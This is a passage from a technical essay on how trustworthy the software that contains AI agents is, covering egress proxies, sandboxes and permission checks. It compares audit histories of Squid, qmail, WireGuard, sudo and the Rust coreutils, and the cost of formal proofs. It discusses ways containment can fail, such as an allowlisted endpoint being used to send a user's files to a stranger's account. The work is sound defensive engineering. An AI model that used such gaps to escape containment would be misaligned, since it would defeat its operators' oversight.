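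An operator choosing an established tool should therefore ask when its developers last rewrote the parts that enforce containment. The newest release of a 20-year-old program may contain a parser that someone wrote last month, while a stable version that receives only security fixes gets the benefit of age.

### Wide use is different from long attack

Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted ordinary use as a test of security because honest users rarely run into security flaws. A rough comparison of Linux data fits this view, since vulnerabilities lasted longer on average than bugs in general. Qu (2026) traced 125,183 bugs in the kernel and found that they lasted 2.1 years on average. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* puts the median at only 0.7 years. The 885 Linux vulnerabilities of known origin studied by Alexopoulos and colleagues lasted 3.6 years on average. Some of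 the difference arises because bugs that developers fix before a release often get no CVE number, so the list of vulnerabilities leaves out many short-lived ones.

Exposure also varies within a single program. Bugs in the kernel's drivers for CAN bus, a network used in vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average, twice as long as kernel bugs in general. One bug in netfilter, the part of Linux that enforces rules on network traffic, went unnoticed for 19 years.

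Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, advises against using a program's past number of bugs to judge how hard it is to break, and suggests asking instead how extensively people have audited it, who they were and how complex the newly found flaws are. Christey's example is the mail server Sendmail, which had a notorious record but whose recent holes were complex and far from obvious. If new reports still describe simple mistakes, the easy flaws have not run out, however popular the program is.

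Age and use are good evidence that code can contain an agent only when the code has served as a security boundary. This means that hostile people have long had the opportunity and a reason to cross it, and its developers have treated each crossing as a vulnerability to fix. Hypervisors have this kind of history because cloud companies use them to separate customers who have no reason to trust one another. Log4j had an enormous number of users but no such history, because few people thought of a log message as a way to attack a system. Artifactory, a popular server for storing software packages, has mostly served developers who wanted it to work, so its long use is weak evidence that it can hold back a program trying to get out.

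The same component can be hardened in one role and nearly untested in another. A proxy that has filtered office web traffic for 20 years has faced outside attackers and some curious employees, but probably few users who would spend hours testing how it reads a hostname. Operators can reduce this problem by exposing only the parts that have been tested in a similar role. With seccomp, for example, they can block system calls that lead to rarely used areas of the Linux kernel, so the agent can reach mainly code that others have attacked for years.

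## How much of the code has anyone examined?

People can find flaws in old code by reading it as well as by attacking it. Calling a program "audited" can mean that its source code is public for anyone to read, that a specialist spent some days reviewing part of it and wrote a report, or that a second developer reads every change before the project accepts it. One of these can be true without the others, and none of them means that anyone has read the whole program.

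### Public source code

The usual argument for public code is the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", known as Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. The critic Levy replied, "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?" Both remarks appear in the article *Is open source security a myth*.

Very few people read OpenSSL's code before the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a web server's memory, including passwords and private keys. The flaw was in OpenSSL from a March 2012 release until its discovery in April 2014. *Are All Bugs Shallow?*, by the security company Mend, contrasts that delay with the library's massive adoption. Much of the encrypted web relied on OpenSSL, but only one person worked on it full time, and the project received about $2,000 a year in donations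 plus some contract income. A second developer had reviewed the faulty change without noticing that it failed to check a number sent by the other computer. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, later said that "the eyeballs weren't really looking" in such cases, according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015).

Meneely and Williams (2009) also tested Linus's law statistically, by comparing known vulnerabilities in the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel with records of who had changed each file. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Files that many people edit tend to be large, central and often revised, which gives more chances for mistakes, so the result doesn't show that adding developers causes vulnerabilities. The figure also concerns people who write code, whereas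 Raymond's claim is mostly about people who read it.

A later study of Chromium came closer to that claim. In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (2014), Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues found that files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, after allowing for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on vulnerability fixes. Developers may call in more reviewers for code that already looks risky, so the first result doesn't show that extra reviewers are useless.

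*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), however, cites an earlier study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. The conflicting findings are easier to reconcile if reviewers' experience matters more than their number. If so, the number of users or contributors is poor evidence that qualified people have examined an enforcement component.

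### Review of every change

Some projects require a second developer to approve each change, but many of the packages that programs import do not. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) presents a tool that measures how much of the changed code in a package update had gone through review. In 52.5% of updates, only part of the changed code had been reviewed. Only 9.0% of packages had full review for every update in the sample, and even some of the most used packages introduced unreviewed code.

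The tool also found that 20.1% of the updates contained at least one file that did not come from the package's public repository. Most of these files are probably harmless, such as those generated by a build script, but someone who reads only the repository will never see them.

In 2024 an attacker exploited this gap in xz, a compression library included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work since 2021 and had gradually taken over much of the maintenance from a single overworked volunteer. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that could have given the attacker control of machines through their remote-login service. The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data, and the piece that activated it was only in the release archives, not in the public repository. Reviewing every change would have given little protection, because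 the attacker was one of the people who approved changes.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the first of those releases, while investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test versions and fast-moving editions of Linux. Freund was able to take the library apart and publish the findings because the software was open. But Freund had not set out to review xz, and a backdoor that slowed logins less might have lasted much longer.

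A stranger is unlikely to take over an operator's private proxy, but the proxy will usually import packages, and some of those may depend on one tired volunteer. The operator's colleagues can review every line they wrote and still ship code that nobody they know has read.

### What an audit covers

A useful audit report gives the exact version examined, the parts in scope, the methods used and the number of days spent. The audit doesn't cover later versions and, unless the report says otherwise, it also excludes imported libraries, the build process and the operator's own configuration. An audit from 2021 may therefore cover very little of what an operator installs in 2026.

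Squid is the established alternative to a home-made egress proxy. In 2021 the security researcher Joshua Rogers audited version 5.0.5 by reading the code, fuzzing it and running automated scans of the source. He covered nearly every component and all the protocols that Squid supported. In *55 Vulnerabilities in Squid Caching Proxy and 35 0days*, he reports finding 55 vulnerabilities and 26 other bugs in Squid, which he says has more than 2.5 million installations on the internet.

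Two and a half years later, 35 of the 55 were still unfixed, and Rogers (2023) published the findings in *Squid Caching Proxy Security Audit*. Most had no CVE number, so an operator who checked the public register would have missed them. According to Rogers, the maintainers had been helpful, but there were too few of them to do the repairs.

The total of 55 flaws overstates the danger to an operator who only wants to filter an agent's traffic. Rogers listed them under 45 headings, at least 25 of which describe a crash or a failed internal check that stops the program. When the program stops, the agent's limits usually stay in place. None of the headings describes a mistake in Squid's access rules, but several describe memory errors, which can be far more serious.

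Much of the list concerns features that an agent's egress proxy rarely needs. Ten headings cover Edge Side Includes (ESI), a way of assembling web pages from fragments, and eight more cover FTP, Gopher and other old ways of locating or fetching files.

The figure of 35 unfixed flaws is also out of date. Chemolli (2024) wrote in *Squid Project Status with regard to "Joshua 55" vulnerabilities* that the Squid developers had dealt with the "vast majority" of the high-impact ones by October 2024. Those still open were in three features, two of them off by default and the third, ESI, off in the default build since version 6.10. The developers removed ESI from version 7. They no longer had the resources to support version 5, the series that Rogers had audited.

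People have kept finding new flaws in Squid. In June 2026 the project disclosed one in its FTP code that could leak fragments of other users' traffic. *Squidbleed (CVE-2026-47729)* (Lam, 2026) traces it to a change from January 1997. The 2021 audit covered the FTP code and found other faults there but missed this one, so even a wide, competent and productive audit can miss a serious flaw in a component it examined. The flaw could be exploited only if the proxy was allowed to reach a file server under the attacker's control, and most encrypted traffic was safe. Three parties reported it independently within about nine weeks, at least one of them with the help of an AI model, and *SQUID-2026:4 Memory disclosure in FTP gateway* (Jeffries, 2026) credits all three.

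Version 7.6 fixed that flaw and a memory-corruption error that the project describes in *SQUID-2026:5 Memory corruption in cache_digest reply handling* (2026). Version 7.7 followed in August (Chemolli, *Squid version 7.7 is available*, 2026). In September, the French government's computer emergency team warned of further flaws in all earlier versions, including some that let an attacker bypass a security policy (CERT-FR, *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Squid*). Policy bypasses matter most for containment, but the notice doesn't specify which policy was at risk.

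Many operators will not have the newest version. Chemolli (2025) told the other developers in *Squid v8 release schedule proposal* that Squid 7 had come out too late for the upcoming Debian release, which would ship 6.13 instead. Users of such a package depend on the distribution to backport security fixes to the older series. An operator who wants to use Squid as an egress proxy should check that the package includes those fixes, or install 7.7 or later, and in either case switch off FTP and everything else the agent doesn't need.

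### How much reviewers find

Someone who reads the right code may still miss the flaw. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and nobody found all seven. The developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors ...*, a Berkeley dissertation that includes the experiment, concludes that reviewers were not very effective overall, that they varied widely, and that neither experience nor education predicted who would do well.

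Instructions can make a large difference. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two well-known flaws in a change to a Java program and gave the change to 150 reviewers, most of them working software engineers. They told some reviewers of their interest in security problems and asked the rest just to review the code.

| Planted flaw | Found by 33 reviewers with no security instruction | Found by 117 reviewers told to look for security problems |
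|---|---|---|
| An error message containing sensitive data | 3% | 46% |
| An outdated method of protecting passwords | 21% | 62% |

The effect was an eightfold increase in the odds of finding a flaw, though Braz and colleagues describe it as an eightfold increase in probability. The share of reviewers who found the password flaw roughly tripled. Giving them a security checklist as well made no significant difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to the planted flaws.

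Ordinary change review is therefore little evidence that code is secure unless somebody has asked the reviewers to check for security. One participant who missed the password flaw explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." A small team may not have one. Reviewers on real projects also seem to pay little attention to security. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016), cited in the 2021 survey by Braz and colleagues, found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium concerned possible security flaws.

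The type of flaw matters too. In a 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues gave 146 participants a code change of about 140 lines that failed to check its input. In one version, the failure allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases. In the other, the program accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense. Participants found the SQL injection flaw much more readily. After the first review, the researchers told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again, but 60 of the 146 still couldn't find it.

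That result is worrying for custom control infrastructure, whose typical mistakes are failures to check input, such as a proxy accepting a hostname it should refuse. These mistakes often lack a familiar pattern for a reviewer to recognise. However, the participants were volunteers in an online experiment and had no stake in the program. A specialist hired to examine a sandbox should do better, though the results from the 30 hired developers are a reason not to assume so.

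More reviewers help if they miss different things. If five people each have a 46% chance of finding a flaw and their results are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.54⁵, or 95%. At 3% each, the chance is only 14%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because lack of knowledge was a common reason participants gave for missing the password flaw, and five people with the same gap in their knowledge will all miss it.

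### Reading time for small and large programs

Advice on how fast to review code often comes from a study of about 2,500 code reviews at the network company Cisco. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they reviewed more than 200 lines at a time. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reviewing at most 200–400 lines at a time and fewer than 500 an hour. The engineer Jack Ganssle, writing about the same study, says reviewers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less and got worse after about an hour. The study counted every change that a review prompted as a defect, so many of the defects were probably just untidy code.

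Kemerer and Paulk favour a slower pace in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009). In two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, they found that developers who reviewed their own code at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of its defects. Neither study measured how fast someone can read and still find vulnerabilities, and that may require reading even more slowly.

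The table below applies these rates to the 2,000-line proxy from the earlier example, to the same proxy with 30,000 lines of imported libraries, and to an established tool of 500,000 lines.

| Reading rate | 2,000 lines | 32,000 lines | 500,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 10 hours | 160 hours | 2,500 hours |
| 300 lines an hour | 7 hours | 107 hours | 1,667 hours |
| 500 lines an hour | 4 hours | 64 hours | 1,000 hours |

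A reviewer who can read closely for four hours a day, 220 days a year, would need one to three days for the small proxy and between 1.1 and 2.8 years for the large tool, whose developers will have changed it long before the reviewer finishes. An audit of 20 working days at 300 lines an hour would cover 24,000 lines, less than 5% of the large tool. In practice, auditors do better than this because they concentrate on the exposed parts and use fuzzers and other tools to cover more of the code, as Rogers did with Squid.

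Small code also makes repeated reading practical. Five specialists could each read the whole 2,000-line proxy at 300 lines an hour in a combined 33 hours or so, less than one person's working week. Reading the large tool the same way would take more than 8,000 hours. Short of a formal proof, no other way of checking the code covers every line with so little work.

Small code is easier to audit, but that helps only if people read it, and a private proxy has no outside readers by default. A proper review needs people who didn't design the proxy, know how attackers abuse web requests, and have the explicit task of finding a way past its rules. They also need a written statement of what the proxy must refuse. Without one, they can confirm that the code does what its author intended but miss that the intention was wrong, as with Anthropic's first Cowork proxy.

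Libraries make the advantage of small code much smaller. With 30,000 imported lines, reading all the code once at 300 lines an hour takes 107 hours instead of seven, and reading it five times takes 533. Most operators will trust the libraries instead, so the "small" option will depend largely on established code whose updates may have been only partly reviewed. An operator can reduce this dependence by importing less, for example by checking hostnames without decrypting the traffic, as Claude Code's built-in proxy does.

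Every later change also makes the review less complete. For a large tool, reviewers can practically read only the changes, and even that takes 100–250 hours a year if developers alter a tenth of a 500,000-line program annually. A reviewer can reread the entire small proxy in a day or two before each release, and so catch a new line that is harmless by itself but breaks an assumption elsewhere in the code.

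## What has happened when a small program replaced an established one?

Several small or rewritten programs have replaced established ones. These cases are the closest thing to an experiment in the public record, because both programs do the same work. The comparisons are still unfair, because the new programs' developers had seen the old program's mistakes and usually chose what to leave out. The table gives the year of each program's first public release, and the sizes for sudo and the network programs are rough.

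| Replacement | Established program | Size, replacement first | What the replacement leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| qmail, a mail server (1996) | sendmail (early 1980s) | 124,540 and 232,188 words of code | Later additions to email, such as encrypted connections |
| WireGuard, for private network connections (2016) | OpenVPN (2001) and IPsec (1990s) | Under 4,000 lines; about 100,000 for OpenVPN and several hundred thousand for a full IPsec system | Choice of ciphers, passwords, assignment of addresses |
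| doas, for running commands as another user (2015) | sudo (1980) | About 1,000 lines; more than 100,000 | Most configuration options, plugins |
| sudo-rs (2023) | sudo (1980) | Tens of thousands of lines; more than 100,000 | Rarely used features |
| uutils coreutils, basic file and text commands (2013) | GNU coreutils (around 1990) | More than 100 commands each | Nothing by intention |
| LibreSSL and BoringSSL (2014) | OpenSSL (1998) | 22% and 70% of the copied code deleted | Old platforms and protocols |

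### qmail and sendmail

The mathematician Daniel J. Bernstein began writing qmail in 1995 out of frustration with security holes in sendmail, then the internet's most popular mail server. *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (Bernstein, 2007) counts 14 sendmail holes announced in 1996 and 1997, after which Bernstein stopped counting. Another sendmail hole forced an emergency release as late as 2006. In 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. Ten years later nobody had claimed the money, although more than a million mail servers ran the program.

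Small size explains only part of this record. Sendmail had just under twice as many words of code as qmail, but its release notes listed hundreds of bugs, while Bernstein knew of four in qmail's 1.0 releases. Even if sendmail had only 200, its bug rate per word would be about 27 times qmail's, though the two projects may have counted bugs differently.

Bernstein's own explanation is that qmail had very few bugs. It split its work among several programs with limited privileges. The original documentation presented this as a safeguard, but the 2007 review concludes that it "didn't help at all". An attacker who took over the part that sends mail could still have stolen or altered every outgoing message, so all of qmail's code had to be correct.

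qmail was smaller than Sendmail partly because it left some work to the operating system. Sendmail had its own code for checking whether a user could read a file of delivery instructions, and that code had contained quite a few bugs. qmail starts a delivery program under the user's own account and lets the kernel do the check. An operator can similarly keep a sandbox small by leaving enforcement to established components.

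In 2005 the researcher Georgi Guninski reported three flaws in qmail, in which a number could grow too large for the space reserved for it. Bernstein denied that they mattered, arguing that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to the program that receives mail. Fifteen years later the security company Qualys rediscovered the flaws, which were still unfixed. Packagers did limit the receiving program's memory, but the program that delivers mail to local users had the same flaws, and no package that Qualys examined limited its memory. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) reports a successful attack on a default installation. The attack could run commands as almost any user except root, the administrator account with full control of the system.

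Bernstein replied that qmail's documentation had mentioned the assumption for years, and he recommended a memory limit for every qmail service. Qualys explained the next day that the bounty went unpaid because Bernstein blamed the operating system's startup scripts. Short programs often stay short by relying on something outside them to enforce a limit. Whoever installs one has to know this and make sure the limit is still enforced as computers change.

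In earlier notes on qmail's design, Bernstein also argued that "security holes can't show up in features that don't exist", but users still wanted some of those features. TRS-80 (2007), in *Daniel Bernstein*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, complained of having to "play patch roulette" for things such as encrypted connections because qmail was not updated. Copsewood (2007), in *security based on whose definition ?*, pointed out that unmodified qmail accepted mail for addresses that did not exist and then returned it to the supposed sender, whose address a spammer had often forged. Debian's package included an add-on that checked addresses first, but another developer had written it and Bernstein's guarantee did not cover it. Qualys found two minor flaws in the add-on, one of which let some invalid addresses through.

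Sendmail was also a weak program to compare qmail with. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, accuses Bernstein of ignoring Postfix, Exim and Courier, which were more relevant rivals by then. Postfix has a good security record too, despite doing much more than qmail. OpenSMTPD, a compact mail server from the security-minded OpenBSD project, has a worse one. In 2020 Qualys disclosed that a faulty check of the sender's address could have let an attacker run commands as root since 2018.

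### WireGuard, OpenVPN and IPsec

WireGuard creates encrypted connections between computers, as OpenVPN and IPsec did before it. Its author, Jason Donenfeld, kept the Linux version under 4,000 lines, excluding the cryptographic routines, so that one person could review it. OpenVPN and IPsec let the two computers negotiate which ciphers to use. WireGuard has one fixed set, so it needs no negotiation code, but everyone would have to upgrade if one of the ciphers proved weak.

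Both older systems have had serious flaws. OpenVPN normally relies on OpenSSL, so Heartbleed exposed its servers too. In 2017 the researcher Guido Vranken found four more vulnerabilities in OpenVPN by fuzzing, soon after two separate audits. In 2022 researchers disclosed a memory error in Linux's IPsec code that could let an ordinary local user take over the machine. By the end of 2024 nobody had published a comparable flaw in WireGuard's Linux code. That code received several CVE numbers that year for faults such as crashes and timing errors, but the kernel's developers had just begun assigning numbers to almost any bug fix that might affect security.

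A second implementation of the same small design went badly. The network company Netgate paid a developer to write WireGuard for the FreeBSD kernel, and FreeBSD had already accepted the code for version 13 when Donenfeld examined it in early 2021. Donenfeld reported buffer overflows, missing parts of the protocol and validation functions that simply returned "true". FreeBSD removed the code before the release, but Netgate had already shipped it in its own firewall software. The simple design made the faults easier for an expert to recognise but did not prevent a less careful author from making them.

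Businesses also need the account management that WireGuard leaves out, and suppliers build it around the small core. Tailscale, one such supplier, disclosed in 2022 that a flaw in its Windows program could let a malicious website run code on a customer's computer. The flaw was in Tailscale's own software, which WireGuard's line count doesn't include.

### sudo, doas and sudo-rs

sudo lets a permitted user run a command with another user's powers, usually root's. It has much in common with an agent's permission layer, since it reads a set of rules and decides whether a request may go ahead.

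In January 2021 Qualys disclosed a memory error in sudo that let any local user become root on a default installation. A change made in July 2011 had introduced the error, which remained for almost ten years even though attackers had every reason to study sudo. In June 2025 Rich Mirch, of the security company Stratascale, disclosed two more flaws. One was about 12 years old, and the other, rated critical, was in an option that sudo's developers had changed only two years earlier.

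The OpenBSD developer Ted Unangst wrote doas for people who needed only a little of what sudo does. It has none of the code in which those three flaws occurred. Its problems began when other developers adapted it to other systems. One port had to replace a function that only OpenBSD provided, and the replacement could make doas run a command as root when the requested user did not exist. The same port failed to change a user's group memberships properly. In another port, OpenDoas, some privileged commands wrongly inherited the caller's list of folders to search for programs. These flaws occurred even though both ports were short enough to read in an afternoon. The original was short partly because it relied on code in OpenBSD, which developers had to replace when they moved doas to other systems.

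sudo-rs is a rewrite in Rust that leaves out many of sudo's rarely used features, including the option behind the critical 2025 flaw. Its developers also cut the number of outside packages it depended on from 135 to three. An audit in 2023 still found that certain user names could make it damage files elsewhere on the system.

Ubuntu made sudo-rs the default in version 25.10, released in October 2025, and kept the original sudo as a fallback, according to TurboGeek. A month later, the developers disclosed two more flaws in sudo-rs. One could display a half-typed password after a timeout, and the other recorded the wrong user as having authenticated. These were milder than sudo's worst flaws, and neither was a memory error. But sudo-rs was only two years old, and sudo's worst flaw went undiscovered for almost ten years.

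### Ubuntu's rewritten core utilities

The GNU core utilities are the commands Linux users and scripts rely on to copy, delete, list and sort files. uutils coreutils is a Rust rewrite that aims to behave just like them. In a 2025 announcement, Ubuntu argued that Rust would make contributors less likely to add unsafe code by accident. It made the rewrite the default in version 25.10.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, then hired the security firm Zellic to audit the rewrite before the next long-term release. Zellic reported 113 issues between December 2025 and March 2026, according to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*. The first 73 were in the most security-sensitive commands, and Zellic rated seven of them critical and 11 high. Forty-four of the issues received CVE numbers.

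None of the 44 was a classic memory error. Heise's *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0* reports that the maintainers described them as differences from the GNU commands that can affect security. Corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* notes that Rust's compiler and standard checking tools caught none of them.

Many of the flaws arose because a command checked or created a file and then returned to it by name, and in between another user could put something else under that name. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reproduces at least 11 descriptions of flaws of this type. It also reproduces at least nine descriptions that contrast the new command's behaviour with the GNU version's.

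The new command for deleting files, for example, should refuse to delete the root folder, which contains everything on the machine. It checked how the path was written, so it did not recognise a link to that folder. Comparing the identity of the folder itself is safer. An agent's permission check can fail in the same way if it compares the text of a path or command that the operating system then interprets differently.

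Another flaw in uutils closely resembled the critical one in sudo. The rewritten chroot command, which confines a program to one folder, could load code from that folder while it still had root's powers. Both mistakes were in recently written code, even though sudo is an old program and uutils is a new one written in Rust.

Ubuntu 26.04 went back to the GNU commands for copying, moving and deleting files. Funk found three other flaws in a fully updated installation, but admitted that working on GNU coreutils might have led to an overestimate of their impact. In May, the Canonical engineer Johnsson announced in *Move all utilities to use rust-coreutils as provider* (2026) that the development version would use all the Rust commands again, partly to find new issues. Ubuntu 26.10 completed the switch after the uutils developers fixed the timing flaws, according to Sneddon's *Ubuntu 26.10 completes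 transition to Rust-based coreutils* (2026). Holwerda, in an article of the same name (2026), was hesitant about replacing "battle-tested utilities", but noted that Ubuntu's users would find the problems before other Linux distributions followed.

By November 2026 the rewrite passed 684 of 718 GNU tests (95.26%), according to OpenNET's *Выпуск uutils 0.13, варианта GNU Coreutils на языке Rust* (2026). Its developers had also found GNU behaviour that GNU's tests did not cover, and had contributed 82 changes to GNU, mostly new tests and small fixes. A rewrite could therefore pass every test and still lack some of the behaviour that the GNU code had accumulated over decades.

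The audit did not cover how developers build and package the commands. A reader of Ubuntu's announcement counted 409 outside packages bundled with the source and asked whether anyone had audited them, but got no clear answer. In November the project disclosed four more flaws, all already fixed. The worst, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, was in the build process, which could turn text from a translation file into program code. A malicious translator might have got such text past reviewers, who tend to concentrate on code files.

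GNU coreutils has also had flaws. karkhaz (2021), in a comment on *Rewriting the GNU Coreutils in Rust*, quotes a 2008 paper in which the automated testing tool KLEE found ten bugs, usually memory errors that caused crashes. Three dated from 1992 or earlier. Ubuntu gave a 2025 flaw only a low severity rating, according to OSV's *USN-8697-1*. Comparing GNU's CVE count with the rewrite's would be misleading, because paid specialists spent about four months looking for flaws in the rewrite. The descriptions of the flaws are better evidence because they show which precautions GNU had and the rewrite lacked.

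### Does leaving out features explain the results?

A common reading of these cases is that small programs gain by dropping features, while rewrites that keep every feature lose the old code's handling of rare cases. The first claim is well supported. sudo's critical 2025 flaw did not affect doas or sudo-rs because they lacked the vulnerable feature. BoringSSL avoided many of OpenSSL's later flaws, also by omitting features. In 2022 OpenSSL fixed two serious memory errors in code written for version 3.0, and neither BoringSSL nor LibreSSL contained that code. Amazon's Firecracker applies the same idea to virtual machines by simulating far fewer devices than the established QEMU.

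qmail fits less well. Bernstein says that differences in features do not explain why sendmail was so much larger, since most of the code in both programs did the basic work of a mail server. qmail did that work with less code and far fewer mistakes per word.

Small programs can also lose old precautions. The ports of doas lost some, and so did LibreSSL while its team was deleting code. LibreSSL's first release for other systems, in July 2014, could in rare circumstances give two Linux processes the same random numbers, which can expose secret keys. OpenSSL gave them different numbers in the same test. The LibreSSL developers had designed their generator around OpenBSD, where the problem did not arise.

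A replacement therefore avoids the flaws in any code it leaves out, but its new code may introduce others. That risk seems highest where correct behaviour depends on the operating system, timing or how another program reads the same text. It seems lower where a short specification defines nearly all of the program's behaviour, as with WireGuard.

For an AI agent, an egress proxy that accepts a few exact hostnames and refuses anything unusual is closer to WireGuard. A home-made check on file paths or shell commands is closer to the core utilities, because it has to interpret its input exactly as the system will. An operator has more reason to write the proxy than the path check, because the operating system's own access controls can usually replace the path check.

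### Other differences between the programs

Who writes the code may matter more than how small it is. Bernstein and Donenfeld are unusually skilled, and the FreeBSD version of WireGuard is the nearest thing to a test of the same design implemented by someone else. An operator who cites qmail to justify a custom proxy is also assuming that the proxy's author is about as careful as Bernstein.

Attackers studied some of these programs more than others. qmail ran on more than a million servers, so its record is unlikely to be due to attackers ignoring it. doas has far fewer users than sudo, so its short list of flaws is weaker evidence of security.

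The programming language also complicates comparisons between old and new programs. Rust would probably have prevented sudo's ten-year-old memory error regardless of the program's size. qmail, doas and WireGuard's Linux code are all written in C, so memory-safe languages cannot explain their records.

People also remember the replacements that succeeded, and these look better than a typical attempt because many small mail servers and network tools must have failed or disappeared without anyone recording their flaws. Every replacement in the table was also public, so strangers could examine it and report mistakes, which is help a private proxy would not get. Guninski, Qualys and Zellic all found flaws that the developers had missed or dismissed.

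## What does it cost to prove a small component correct, and what does the proof cover?

Reading and attacking a program can reveal flaws but cannot show that none are left. Formal verification can rule out chosen kinds of flaw, because a machine-checked proof covers every possible input. For decades it was so expensive that people attempted it only on small programs, which was one of the better arguments for keeping control infrastructure small. In 2026 AI made proofs far cheaper, and some of the new proofs are about large, established programs.

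### An allowlist check, step by step

Suppose an egress proxy has a list A of permitted hostnames, say github.com and pypi.org, and a function allow(h) that decides whether the agent may connect to host h. The specification states what the function must do:

For every string h, allow(h) = true if and only if h is in A.

The implementation compares h with each entry in the list, starting from the first. It returns true as soon as it finds a match, and false if it reaches the end without one.

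The proof works by induction on the length of the list:

1. If the list is empty, the function returns false. No hostname is in an empty list, so the specification holds.
2. Suppose the specification holds for every list of n names, and add a name, a, at the front. If h equals a, the function returns true, and h is indeed in the list. Otherwise the function moves on to the other n names, where we have already supposed that it answers correctly.

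The specification therefore holds for a list of any length and for every hostname, including those no tester would think of. If the programmer had instead checked whether h *ends with* a, the function would accept notgithub.com, which isn't in the list, so nobody could complete step 2. A test would reveal this mistake only if the tester tried such a name.

To prove a real program correct, people write the steps of the proof in a language such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing these proofs is an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

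The proof does not cover several assumptions it depends on. The list has to contain the right names. Every connection has to pass through the check, which is one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The proxy has to connect to the same host it checked, and the domain name system (DNS) has to resolve that host's name to the expected computer. The compiler, operating system and processor have to make the function behave as the proof assumes, and the proof checker must not accept invalid proofs.

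### When the specification leaves something out

Containment needs only half of the specification, namely that if allow(h) is true, then h is in A. A function that refuses every request is useless, but it is safe because it meets that half. Someone who specified only the other half, that every listed host is allowed, could prove a function "correct" even if it accepted every request.

Anthropic's first proxy for Cowork, which checked only destinations, had a subtler gap. Suppose A includes the address of Anthropic's own service, which the agent needs in order to reach its model. A request to that address with a stranger's access token could put the user's files in the stranger's account. The host is in A, so the function accepts the request, exactly as the proof guarantees. A better specification covers the token t as well:

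allow(h, t) = true if and only if h is in A, and either h is not Anthropic's service or t is the token issued to this session.

The new proof is barely longer than the old one. The hard part is realising that the token matters, and a proof checker can't help with that.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how AI can make this problem worse. Researchers gave a model the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45) and asked it to translate the statement into Lean. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. In another test the paper cites, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics passed the checker, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

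A proof may also be about a copy of the program rather than the program itself. If a model rewrites the proxy's code in Lean, it may leave out an error path, and the checker cannot detect the omission. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code mechanically, using fixed rules that people can check.

### The price before AI

seL4, the microkernel discussed earlier, has about 8,700 lines of C. Proving that the C code meets its specification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Klein and colleagues, who reported the result in 2009 in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, attributed about nine of those years to tools and methods that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years.

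Testing and use had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof, which uncovered another 144. The total is about 18 defects per thousand lines, near the upper end of the usual range, even though the code was written by specialists who knew they would have to prove it correct. A short program by a good team can still have many defects, but this code was new and many of its defects may have been harmless.

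Later changes can also require a lot of work. When the team added one feature that altered less than 5% of the code, repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

CompCert is a compiler that turns C code into machine code, with a proof that the machine code behaves as the C code should. It took three person-years and 42,000 lines. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

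SeKVM is closer to what an AI agent's operator needs. In 2021, Li, Li and colleagues at Columbia University split KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, into two parts. A core of about 3,800 lines controls access to the virtual machines' memory, and the rest of KVM and Linux must go through it. They proved that the core protects the virtual machines' data even if an attacker controls everything else on the host. The work took about two person-years. The proof does not cover timing leaks or attacks that only stop a virtual machine from running.

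The seL4 group's rough estimates of cost per line give an idea of what the 2,000-line proxy from earlier sections might have cost to develop:

| Kind of development | Cost per line | Cost of 2,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, good-quality kernel code | $100–200 | $200,000–400,000 |
| seL4, including the proof | about $400 | $800,000 |
| Kernel code certified to a high level by traditional means | about $1,000 | $2 million |

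A proxy should be easier to write than a kernel, so these sums are probably too high, and the ratios are more informative. Proof was cheap compared with traditional certification, which requires extensive documentation and testing but doesn't prove the code correct. Most operators would never have paid for either, because a specialist can read the whole proxy in a day or two. The estimate also leaves out imported libraries. At $400 a line, another 30,000 lines would add $12 million.

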